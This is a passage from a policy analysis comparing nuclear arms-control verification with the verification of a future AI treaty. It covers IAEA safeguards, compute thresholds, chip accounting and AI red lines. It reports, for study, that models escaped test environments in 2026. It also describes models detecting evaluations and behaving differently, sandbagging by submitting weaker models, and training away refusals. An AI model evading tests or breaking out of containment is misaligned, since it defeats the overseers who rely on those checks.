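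Brundage favors an IAEA for AI but sees a warning in the case of Iran. Such an agency would need access to the chip supply chain and the largest data centers, and a reputation for caring only about the facts. Brundage writes that the IAEA largely has comparable access and such a reputation in the nuclear field. Hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, yet Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem and expects it to recur with AI. Inspectors might count every chip a company owns and still not notice that it had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. He hopes that AI systems could serve as auditors and partly solve this problem. That would help only if each side trusted the auditor,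 and the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust one trained in California.

Wasil finds similar problems at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has stronger formal inspection rights than the IAEA. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at very short notice, though none is known to have done so. When the OPCW found in 2021 that Syria had violated the chemical weapons ban, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but no official investigation of the accusation followed.

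Better rules can fix poor detection, as the Additional Protocol partly did. Enforcement is harder to fix because it depends on what the most powerful states want. If an AI agency had to refer violations to the Security Council, the United States and China, whose AI projects worry people most, could each veto any action against itself. OpenAI's leaders could have learned this from the IAEA's statute, so the omission reflects a gap in expertise, but closing that gap would not solve the problem of how to coerce a superpower.

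### Whether governments would agree to an agency

Some nonproliferation specialists think the proposal comes too early. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, responded to OpenAI's suggestion within weeks, arguing that states act together against a danger only after they agree on what it is and that it is credible. He thought it was clear how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could. Afina and Lewis likewise saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI, and worried that speculation about one was distracting from harms AI was already causing.

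They wrote in June 2023, and governments have more reason for concern now, because in 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments. Panda and Christopher LaRoche, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that this will be enough to prompt political action. In the Foreign Affairs essay that Minval republished in Russian, they argue that the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage. They say that AI has not had its Hiroshima, the kind of event that turns fear into political action, but that it is too dangerous to wait for one.

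Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she finds that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of atomic energy as officials now are about AI. Several of them thought the spread of the bomb was unstoppable. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 partly to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable and turn public attention away from its military uses. The agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima, and the NPT took effect 13 years after that.

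So governments can build an inspectorate without first agreeing on the danger, and Stewart asks for more consensus than the IAEA's founders had. But if superintelligence arrives within a few years, inspections could come too late. Even after nuclear weapons had caused a catastrophe, governments took a quarter of a century to produce a treaty with general inspections.

Panda and LaRoche also argue that the agency's inspections deserve less credit than admirers give them for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons within a decade, and only nine have them today. Libya, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their pursuit of the bomb under outside pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland found it too expensive. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their efforts after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads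 as apartheid ended. Governments that were determined and could withstand pressure, as in India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, got the bomb.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they are better evidence about which countries sign a treaty than about how well inspections work. Otherwise the point is sound, and advocates of an AI agency should concede it. American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan because both relied on the United States for protection. Small countries that want advanced AI depend on foreign chips and cloud services, and the United States could press them in much the same way, but it has no such leverage over China.

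Private ownership of AI worries Panda and LaRoche too, because companies move faster than states can regulate them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, instead argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that because governments do not let companies own nuclear weapons, they should not leave a comparably dangerous technology to companies either.

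Private ownership does not by itself prevent inspection. Private utilities run reactors in many countries, and the IAEA inspects them because their governments have agreed to it. It matters more whether controls come before the industry does. The government took ownership of all US fissile material in 1946, before a civilian industry existed, and allowed private ownership only in 1964. AI regulators would have to impose controls on companies that already have large investments to protect and considerable influence in Washington.

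In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international institutions. The IAEA's practice partly supports this view, because its inspectors would have little to audit without national accounts of nuclear material. But domestic regulation would then be a first step toward an international agency, so advocates of an IAEA for AI could agree with much of the argument.

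### What inspectors could count

Klyman and Piliero contend that nuclear inspectors have a clear line between peaceful and military work. A country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, which they describe as steps with no peaceful purpose. AI has no such line, because the model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

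The nuclear half of this comparison is wrong. France has separated plutonium for its civilian reactors for decades, and Japan built the Rokkasho plant to do the same. Research reactors in many countries have used highly enriched uranium. Enriching natural uranium to the 4 or 5 percent used in ordinary reactor fuel takes roughly two-thirds or more of the work of enriching it to weapons grade. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have been disputes about where the line between peaceful and military use lies, and that governments drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. They settled on the instruments they were willing to accept, which were seldom the most reliable available.

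Governments might therefore negotiate a line for AI as well. The volume by Kreps and colleagues raises the possibility of an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. But nuclear negotiators could rely on physical differences, such as the enrichment level of a sample, and a bomb requires material that most of the economy never uses. The same copy of an AI model can do both harmless and harmful work. Klyman and Piliero overstate how sharp the nuclear line is, but the two technologies still differ in this respect.

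Afina and Lewis also object that the IAEA's methods would not work on AI. Inspectors can detect minute traces of plutonium and enriched uranium, which have distinctive signatures, whereas AI is essentially software. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which examines products before they go on sale, together with an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Those models suit commercial products, but a product regulator would be of little use against a secret military project, because nobody would submit it for approval.

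Their objection is strongest for a model's weights. Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, whereas copying a set of weights leaves the original in place and the accounts still balance. Once a company publishes the weights, accounting for them no longer serves a purpose. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose capability that others can improve.

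Chips are more promising because they are physical objects that nobody can copy like a file, and an inspector could check their serial numbers against a factory's sales records. However, stocktaking reveals diverted uranium because the material is missing, but it would not reveal that a chip had spent three weeks training a forbidden model, because the chip would still be there. An agency would have to monitor how owners use their chips as well as where they keep them, so it would rely far more on the equivalent of seals and cameras than on stocktaking.

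### Who controls the supply

Brundage thinks computing hardware would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology because the most advanced chips all depend on TSMC and ASML, whereas nine states have already built nuclear weapons. In AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz reply that this advantage is temporary. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to make their own. Better algorithms may also reduce the need for the best hardware.

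The disagreement is largely about how long a chip regime could last. The nuclear regime has lasted more than half a century even though many countries have uranium ore. Chips have far fewer suppliers, but China could plausibly end their dominance within a decade or two. If so, a chip regime might work well temporarily but would be a poor permanent arrangement.

Wasil defends an AI agency, though he expects compliance with any agreement to rise and fall. He does not want to postpone advanced AI forever. The agency would aim to keep rival projects in check while a joint international laboratory worked out how to build superintelligence safely, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. An agreement might not last that long. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect, because a new president disliked it.

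Belfield's proposal comes closest to using the supply of chips as the nuclear powers used the supply of reactors and fuel. He would offer powerful chips to countries that regulate AI adequately, much as the NPT promises civilian nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. This answers Panda and LaRoche's complaint about superpower pressure rather well, because it would use that pressure openly. It also gives governments a reason to start with domestic regulation, which Panda and LaRoche consider most urgent.

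The NPT works less well as a model for the United States and China, because it largely exempts the five states it recognizes as nuclear-armed from inspection. For 2024, the agency drew conclusions about these states' nuclear material only at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under an AI treaty that copied the NPT, inspectors would examine Brazil's data centers thoroughly but have no access to most of those in Texas and Inner Mongolia. That might keep dangerous AI from spreading, but it would not slow the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. To slow them, a treaty would have to subject them to the same inspections as everyone else, which neither has accepted for its nuclear weapons program.

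Brundage argues that hardly any government wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so an agency could begin by auditing everyone against minimum standards for these risks. The nuclear critics have little to say about this possibility, perhaps because safeguards assume that the country under inspection may be cheating. A government that feared losing control of a model built by one of its own companies would want competent inspectors for its own sake. The IAEA's work on reactor safety would then be a better precedent than its safeguards. Since the Chernobyl accident in 1986, states have accepted a duty to report serious accidents promptly, and the IAEA runs an emergency center that passes on information and arranges help. Even so, a company that expected to win the AI race might prefer not to know how dangerous its system was.

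### What an AI significant quantity would be

If an agency were to inspect chips, it would have to decide how many were worth worrying about. One approach is to start from a training run of 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in California's 2025 law on advanced models. The time such a run takes is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

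Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use to train models, though a large training run might achieve only 40 percent of that. At 40 percent, 10^26 operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or about 290 days on 10,000.

These times are the equivalent of the time a country needs to turn nuclear material into a bomb. By that standard, the larger cluster resembles separated plutonium, which the IAEA wants to check monthly, and the smaller one resembles low-enriched uranium, which it wants to check yearly. The same formula gives the number of chips that could complete a whole run between two visits.

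| Time between visits | Nuclear material with the same timeliness goal | Chips that could finish 10^26 operations between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium | About 96,000 |
| 90 days | Plutonium in spent fuel | About 32,000 |
| One year | Natural and low-enriched uranium | About 7,900 |

An agency could therefore set the significant quantity at about 8,000 chips if it visited once a year, or about 96,000 if it visited monthly. Visits alone would not work against the largest developers, because a company with a million H100s could finish the run in three days, and newer chips are faster.

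The threshold is much harder to defend than the arithmetic. The 8-kilogram figure for plutonium may be too high, but the people arguing about it know what they are trying to prevent and can estimate how much plutonium a bomb requires. Nobody knows whether a training run of 10^26 operations would produce a dangerous system. Kahn and Horowitz point out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. Without the agreed account of how AI would lead to catastrophe that Stewart demands, an agency cannot say which quantity is significant. It would also have to keep lowering the threshold as developers learned to do more with the same computation, and someone who stole a trained model's weights would not need a training run.

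Continuous monitoring could solve the problem of detecting violations in time. The IAEA already uses instruments that transmit data from some plants without an inspector present, and sensors in a data center might report an unauthorized training run within hours. Responding in time would still be difficult. The Board of Governors normally meets about every three months, and it took three and a half years to refer Iran to the Security Council after the exposure of Natanz. A 29-day training run could begin and end between two board meetings. To stop one, governments would have to agree in advance on how to respond to a reported violation, perhaps by letting the agency shut down the chips without waiting for a vote.

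## The record of arms-control verification

Nuclear-armed rivals that sign a treaty check each other's compliance instead of leaving that to the IAEA, and the United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades about how to do so. In early 1963 they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant seismometers could detect an underground explosion but not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors might have to visit the site. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Nikita Khrushchev had offered three such inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven.

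Suppose that 50 events a year look suspicious, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors pick sites at random. Three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. Inspectors would need to visit 25 sites to have a 50 percent chance. But a country that wants a new weapon may need several tests. If five of the 50 events were tests, three inspections would have about a 28 percent chance of finding at least one, and seven would have about a 55 percent chance. Better seismology would help even more. If scientists could dismiss 40 of the 50 events as earthquakes, three inspections would have a 30 percent chance of finding a single test, and seven would have a 70 percent chance.

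A scientist can calculate these odds but cannot say which are good enough, because that depends on how much harm one secret test would do and how small a risk of exposure would deter a government. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes the figures of three and seven inspections as political judgments about how much doubt each government should accept. Moscow also saw every inspection as an opportunity for American spies. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they disagreed about other things too. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

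Politics also influenced which methods of cheating people took seriously. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the explosion in a large enough cavity. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley explains that opponents of a complete test ban assumed a cheater could find the right rock, dig the cavity and leave no other trace. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to a government that got caught.

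### What the inspectors counted

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) separates treaties that prohibit a weapon from those that limit how many a country may have. The INF Treaty prohibited a class of missiles. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped their number. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits an activity. A prohibition is easier to check than a limit, because a single forbidden missile proves a violation, while an inspector checking a limit needs to know how many missiles there are in total.

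| System | What it checks | Main methods | Intrusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | That no ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km remain | Declarations, short-notice visits, permanent monitoring of one missile plant in each country | Very high | Ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | That each side deploys at most 1,550 long-range warheads, under agreed counting rules | Data exchanges, satellites, up to 18 visits a year | High, but brief | Expired in February 2026 |
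| Test-ban monitoring network, 1996 | Whether anyone has set off a nuclear explosion | About 300 stations that detect vibrations, sound and radioactive traces | Low | Operating, though the treaty is not in force |

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The treaty eliminated the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a similar-looking first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. The method worked because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. Under New START, inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design.

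Neither the INF Treaty nor New START ended because verification had failed. Years after INF inspections had stopped, American intelligence discovered that Russia was testing a banned missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Perry World House blames the loss of New START on the war in Ukraine and on American worries that the US arsenal was too small to deal with China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's.

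The Center for Humane Technology, an American group that wants an AI treaty, attributes nuclear agreements "largely" to technology, because rivals could not trust each other until they had tools to check compliance. This reasonably explains the first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, which relied on satellites, but it does not explain the INF Treaty. Inspectors could have made many of that treaty's simple measurements in 1963, but earlier Soviet leaders rejected inspection visits as spying, and Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. Panda and McKeon conclude that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, both domestic and international. They expect the same for AI, which means good monitoring technology would not be enough to produce a treaty.

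### The Joint Verification Experiment

A compute threshold resembles the limit set by the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which allowed underground nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons and prohibited larger ones. The parties therefore had to measure each explosion as well as detect it. That was difficult, because the same blast shakes the ground more in some kinds of rock than in others. American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anything from 75 to 300. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the administration had misjudged the geology of the Soviet test site.

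In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion at the Nevada Test Site in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. They ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which it shortened showed how fast the wave was traveling and therefore how powerful the explosion was. Seismometers recorded the same blasts, so the two sides could compare the methods. In 1990 the governments agreed on verification rules and finally ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The experiment helped them with a years-long dispute about measurement, but it did not create the political will, since they had already decided to negotiate.

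People who monitor AI would face a similar dispute. Suppose they know that a data center ran 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 20 days but do not know how efficiently. At 30 percent of the chips' full speed, the total would be about 5 × 10^25 operations, half of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. At 60 percent, it would be just over. To find out which is right, they would have to examine the chips' work more closely, which the owner may not allow. A joint experiment could show how much each extra piece of information improves the estimate. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* names as models the 1988 experiment and Project Vela, the American research program that improved the detection of nuclear tests.

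### Baker's lessons for an AI treaty

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examines how well nuclear verification has worked and what that record implies for a treaty on AI training. Baker considers models that need thousands of specialized chips and assumes that monitoring devices built into those chips would do much of the checking.

Baker found that the strictest verification systems for nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans had no known major failures and had detected the few known serious attempts to cheat. Weaker systems did fail, as the IAEA's original safeguards did in Iraq. The strictest systems' record is encouraging but rests on few cases. A system that missed half of all violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The record also omits any violations that were never discovered.

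Baker identifies secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent as the main obstacles to verifying an AI treaty, and argues that preparation could reduce each to a level that governments have accepted before. Nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even disclosed the locations of their nuclear missile bases, so governments might also agree to disclose their data centers. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. Strict verification systems grew out of looser ones, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they risked doing so with long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited verification system for AI that governments could expand quickly when ready.

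The study noted that governments gave AI security too low a priority to sacrifice much for it. They now give it more attention. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes any verification.

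More people are also working on the technology. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, where they discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without full access to it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tests several possible agreements against pessimistic assumptions and says some things can already be verified. But *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a forum post that tries to recruit engineers, describes a field at an early stage that lacks money and talent.

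The nuclear precedents have become less persuasive. No treaty now entitles American and Russian inspectors to visit each other's nuclear forces, so the progress from loose systems to strict ones has reversed. China also took no part in the bilateral inspections that Baker relies on. It admits chemical weapons inspectors and hosts test-ban monitoring stations, but it has never let Americans count its missiles.

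### Why access is dangerous

The covers on New START's warheads dealt with a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman regard as the main reason arms control is so rare. An inspector who sees enough to know that a rival is complying may also see how to defeat it in a war. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow the access that the inspecting state needs. Iraq had good reason to worry about this in the 1990s. American intelligence used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American bombs and missiles hit some of their buildings.

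In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies make this problem worse than others. The difference depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If military use is obvious, inspectors can stay at a distance, and it hardly matters how common the technology is. For example, they can tell an airliner from a bomber without boarding it. If military use is hard to recognize but the technology is confined to a few places, inspectors can look closely without seeing much else. Countries can tolerate IAEA inspections because a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about their conventional forces. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for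 arms control.

Missiles in silos are easy to verify because silos are large, fixed structures that satellites can photograph. Biotechnology is in the dead zone. Daley's example is a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, and may be in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. These problems help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no permanent inspectorate, although negotiators also disagreed about export controls and biological defense research.

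Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too and call proposals for an IAEA for AI "fundamentally flawed". They expect inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms, its training data and how its owner intends to use it. Needing this access is a serious obstacle to any treaty on what models may do or how armies may use them. Help Net Security observes that a model's weights, unlike a missile that gives off neutrons, give no outward sign of whether the model will escalate a conflict or obey an order not to launch.

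The objection is much weaker against a limit on the size of all training runs, because inspectors would only have to tell large runs from small ones, not military from civilian. A run's size depends mostly on chips, electricity and time. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank specializing in nuclear strategy, considers it a category error to apply "count-and-cap verification logic" to AI, which it sees as a general-purpose capability. Yet the institute also says that countries compete over computing power and chip factories, and inspectors could count those.

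Data centers therefore do better than models on Vaynman and Volpe's criterion of distinguishability, but no better on integration. A satellite can find a large data center as easily as a missile silo. But the same chips inside may serve banks, intelligence analysts and weapons designers, so an inspector has the same difficulty as in the factory with the fermenter.

Governments can sometimes make military use of a technology easier to distinguish from civilian use. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them and kept their space rockets above ground to lift heavier satellites. This also let outsiders tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe hope that leading states and companies will deliberately do something similar with AI, for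 example by running military systems on separate hardware or isolated networks. Such measures could help with AI-guided weapons but would do little about superintelligence, which a company could build on ordinary commercial hardware without anyone calling it a weapon.

### Daley's duty to declare large training runs

Daley examines a hypothetical treaty that would require the United States and China to announce any training run above a certain size before it begins. Both could still train whatever they liked, provided they declared it and accepted monitoring. Laws in each country would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare reports based on these records with lists of chips and ask to visit if something looked wrong.

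Even this modest bargain works only if both governments value warning more than secrecy. Daley acknowledges that if the leading government expected its lead to become permanent, it would have no reason to warn its rival. The commitment problem adds another danger, since a frightened rival could learn from a declaration how long it has left to attack.

To check the declarations, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, how much data passes between them, and something about the training itself. A rival could use this information to learn how fast the country can assemble computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which buildings are used for secret government work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its research.

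Even a very limited report would reveal sensitive information. If a laboratory disclosed only the total computation its data center performed each day, a month near full capacity could expose an undeclared training run. The same figures would help Chinese analysts estimate when to expect the next American model, and a sudden drop would reveal a breakdown.

Better analysis makes both uses of the data more effective. Software that can find a hidden training run in noisy records can also find the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when an analyst combines the records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might extract from records it had handed over years earlier. Daley therefore thinks a technically stronger monitor could make agreement harder.

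If better software could find a hidden run in weekly totals where it once needed hourly figures, the parties could exchange less data and still have the same chance of catching a cheat. They would lose that benefit if the monitoring side insisted on hourly figures anyway. Much would therefore depend on whether a treaty let the parties reduce the data as methods improved, and whether it required them to delete old records.

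Daley's remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system would have to separate whether a country is complying from all other information, and the inspected country would be able to check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. New START's warhead covers did this with little more than a piece of cloth. For data centers, researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether a whole system would withstand a determined intelligence service. Filters also cannot stop spies from gathering information by other means.

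A cheater could evade the treaty by hiding a cluster of chips or by splitting a training run among several companies so that each part stayed below the threshold. Better algorithms would also make the threshold outdated, and some recent models gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run to declare. The size of training runs is therefore only a temporary warning sign, and the parties would need to revise what they monitor as the technology changes.

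Daley expects these difficulties to reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the treaty then cite this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He proposes that the parties test claims about cheating in advance, with independent experts and published ranges of uncertainty, so that a politician could not defeat the agreement just by describing a trick that might work.

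### How much doubt to accept

Panda and McKeon also warn against worst-case thinking. They note that governments find it hard to ignore the worst possibilities when a technology could do enormous harm. Fear of a Soviet first strike never stopped influencing American planning. AI raises many equally frightening possibilities, such as a rogue superintelligence or an adversary crossing a crucial threshold first. A government that insisted on ruling out all of them would find no verification system good enough.

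American negotiators eventually settled on a less demanding standard. Paul Nitze, who had worked on the INF Treaty, considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit. That standard suited arsenals of thousands of warheads. If Russia had hidden 50 warheads from New START's inspectors, it would have added about 3 percent to its permitted force, and Washington would have had plenty of time to respond.

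One hidden training run might matter far more than one hidden missile. If it could produce a superintelligence, even the first violation would be significant, and there might be no time to respond. People who demand stricter verification for AI than for missiles are therefore not necessarily being obstructive. A treaty could partly compensate by setting its threshold well below the level its drafters consider dangerous, although they would still be guessing where that level was. A cheater would then have to exceed the limit many times over, using far more chips and power, before it gained anything decisive.

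No single check would have to be close to perfect. In the quarrel over three inspections or seven, each side also had spies and satellites to watch the other. Suppose three independent checks, such as chip records, electricity data and espionage, would each catch half of all violations. Together they would catch 87.5 percent. This figure holds only if the checks are independent. A smuggled cluster with its own power plant might be missing from both the chip records and the electricity data, leaving only espionage, with a 50 percent chance of finding it.

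An imperfect treaty may still be worse than none. Baker points out that weak verification deters cheating less and gives each side more reason to cheat before the other does. Tolerating some doubt about compliance makes sense only if the checks are good enough to make cheating seem not worth the risk. Governments will not know whether they have such checks until someone has built and tested them.

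Panda and McKeon also advise starting the technical work now, even if political agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI, give a reason for urgency in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. They interviewed arms-control negotiators and think a US-China treaty is unlikely under present conditions, but they expect an AI disaster to send the two presidents into hurried talks when nobody has the technology to verify a Chinese promise to stop. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants American officials to use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

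Nuclear history offers some support for developing verification methods before governments agree to use them. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the test ban's monitoring system. Daley thinks that is too long for AI and would prefer short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially. In 1986, American scientists working unofficially set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, two years before the governments held their own joint experiment.

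## Technical evidence on verifying AI red lines

The Group of Scientific Experts knew what its instruments had to detect, because a complete test ban forbids every nuclear explosion and each explosion is a single physical event. Engineers who want to work out how to verify an AI treaty first have to ask what it would forbid. The two best-known lists of red lines mix several kinds of prohibition, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

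### What the red lines forbid

IDAIS's March 2024 Beijing statement contains five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, including by building a new system at least as capable, without human approval and help. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and none should be able to independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the research group FAR.AI.

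The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, give a longer list of examples, divided into uses and behaviors. The table below instead sorts both lists by what each rule would limit.

| What the rule limits | Examples | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No red line on either list, but IDAIS wants governments to register training runs above a compute threshold | Chips, electricity, network traffic and records of the work |
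| Capabilities | Systems able to replicate, mount damaging cyberattacks, help design weapons of mass destruction or deceive their overseers; systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control | Test results for the copy of the model that the developer supplies |
| Behavior | Actions that unduly increase a system's own power | Logs of what the system did, if the operator kept complete ones |
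| Use | Nuclear launch decisions, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, undisclosed impersonation of people, sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children, mass manipulation by superhuman persuaders | Orders, contracts, software and victims, mostly after the event |

The Global Call's organizers classify several prohibitions on capabilities as prohibitions on behavior. These would ban systems "capable of replicating" without authorization, even if they have never done so. An inspector could use a complete log to confirm that a system has never copied itself, but not that it is unable to.

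Some of the red lines are also hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats self-replication as fairly easy to define, because it involves identifiable actions, and power-seeking as much harder. It suggests defining power-seeking as any action that leaves a system substantially more able to achieve its goals in future. By that definition, an AI agent that rented extra servers at its employer's request would be seeking power. One of the Global Call's examples would forbid the uncontrolled release of systems that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how quickly defenders work, so the same model's legal status could change from year to year.

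The World Economic Forum (2025) expects governments to enforce limits on use mostly by punishing violations afterwards, as they do with other rules on human conduct. That could work against mass surveillance, which needs cameras, contractors and many officials, any of whom might reveal it. Punishment would be almost useless after a computer had launched nuclear missiles. American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but inspectors would have to examine launch software to check this, and both countries would be very reluctant to show it to foreigners.

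### Why a capability is harder to check than a warhead

Testing can prove that an AI model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. A tester who watches a model fail to break into a computer network knows only that it failed that time, with those instructions. Someone with more patience or better tools and prompts might have got a different result. By contrast, a New START inspector who counted three covered objects on a missile knew that it carried no more than three warheads.

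If testers make 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, they can be 95 percent confident that it would comply less than once in a thousand times, provided the requests are a fair sample of what users will ask. That could still mean nearly a thousand failures in a million such requests. The assumption of a fair sample is also far too optimistic, because people who want help with a weapon will search for requests that work. The OECD article argues that developers therefore need safe behavior for practically every input, including those designed to trick the system. Even a model that always refuses may contain the information needed to make the weapon, and if its developer has published the weights, others can train the refusals away.

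An AI system's capabilities can also grow after an inspection. A developer can train a finished model further, connect it to new software, let it compute for longer before it answers, or run many copies on one problem. A country can also add warheads to a missile after an inspection, but that takes a crew, a crane and spare warheads, and New START required the two sides to keep each other informed about their missiles. A software change needs none of this and could quickly make recent test results obsolete.

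A model may also detect that it is being tested. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models could often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some behaved differently when they did. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test and polluted more on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to cheat, but a model might learn to do so in training without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could unknowingly give inspectors misleading results. A developer who wanted to deceive inspectors could more simply submit a weaker model for testing and conceal the stronger one.

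IDAIS wants developers to bear the burden of proof, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The OECD article compares this to the licensing of nuclear power plants, whose operators must show that a serious accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor. It concedes that developers probably could not provide such proof for many of today's large language models. A reactor engineer can estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup generators, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a language model. If governments applied the standard literally, it would amount to a ban on many existing systems, and negotiators ought to know that before they adopt it.

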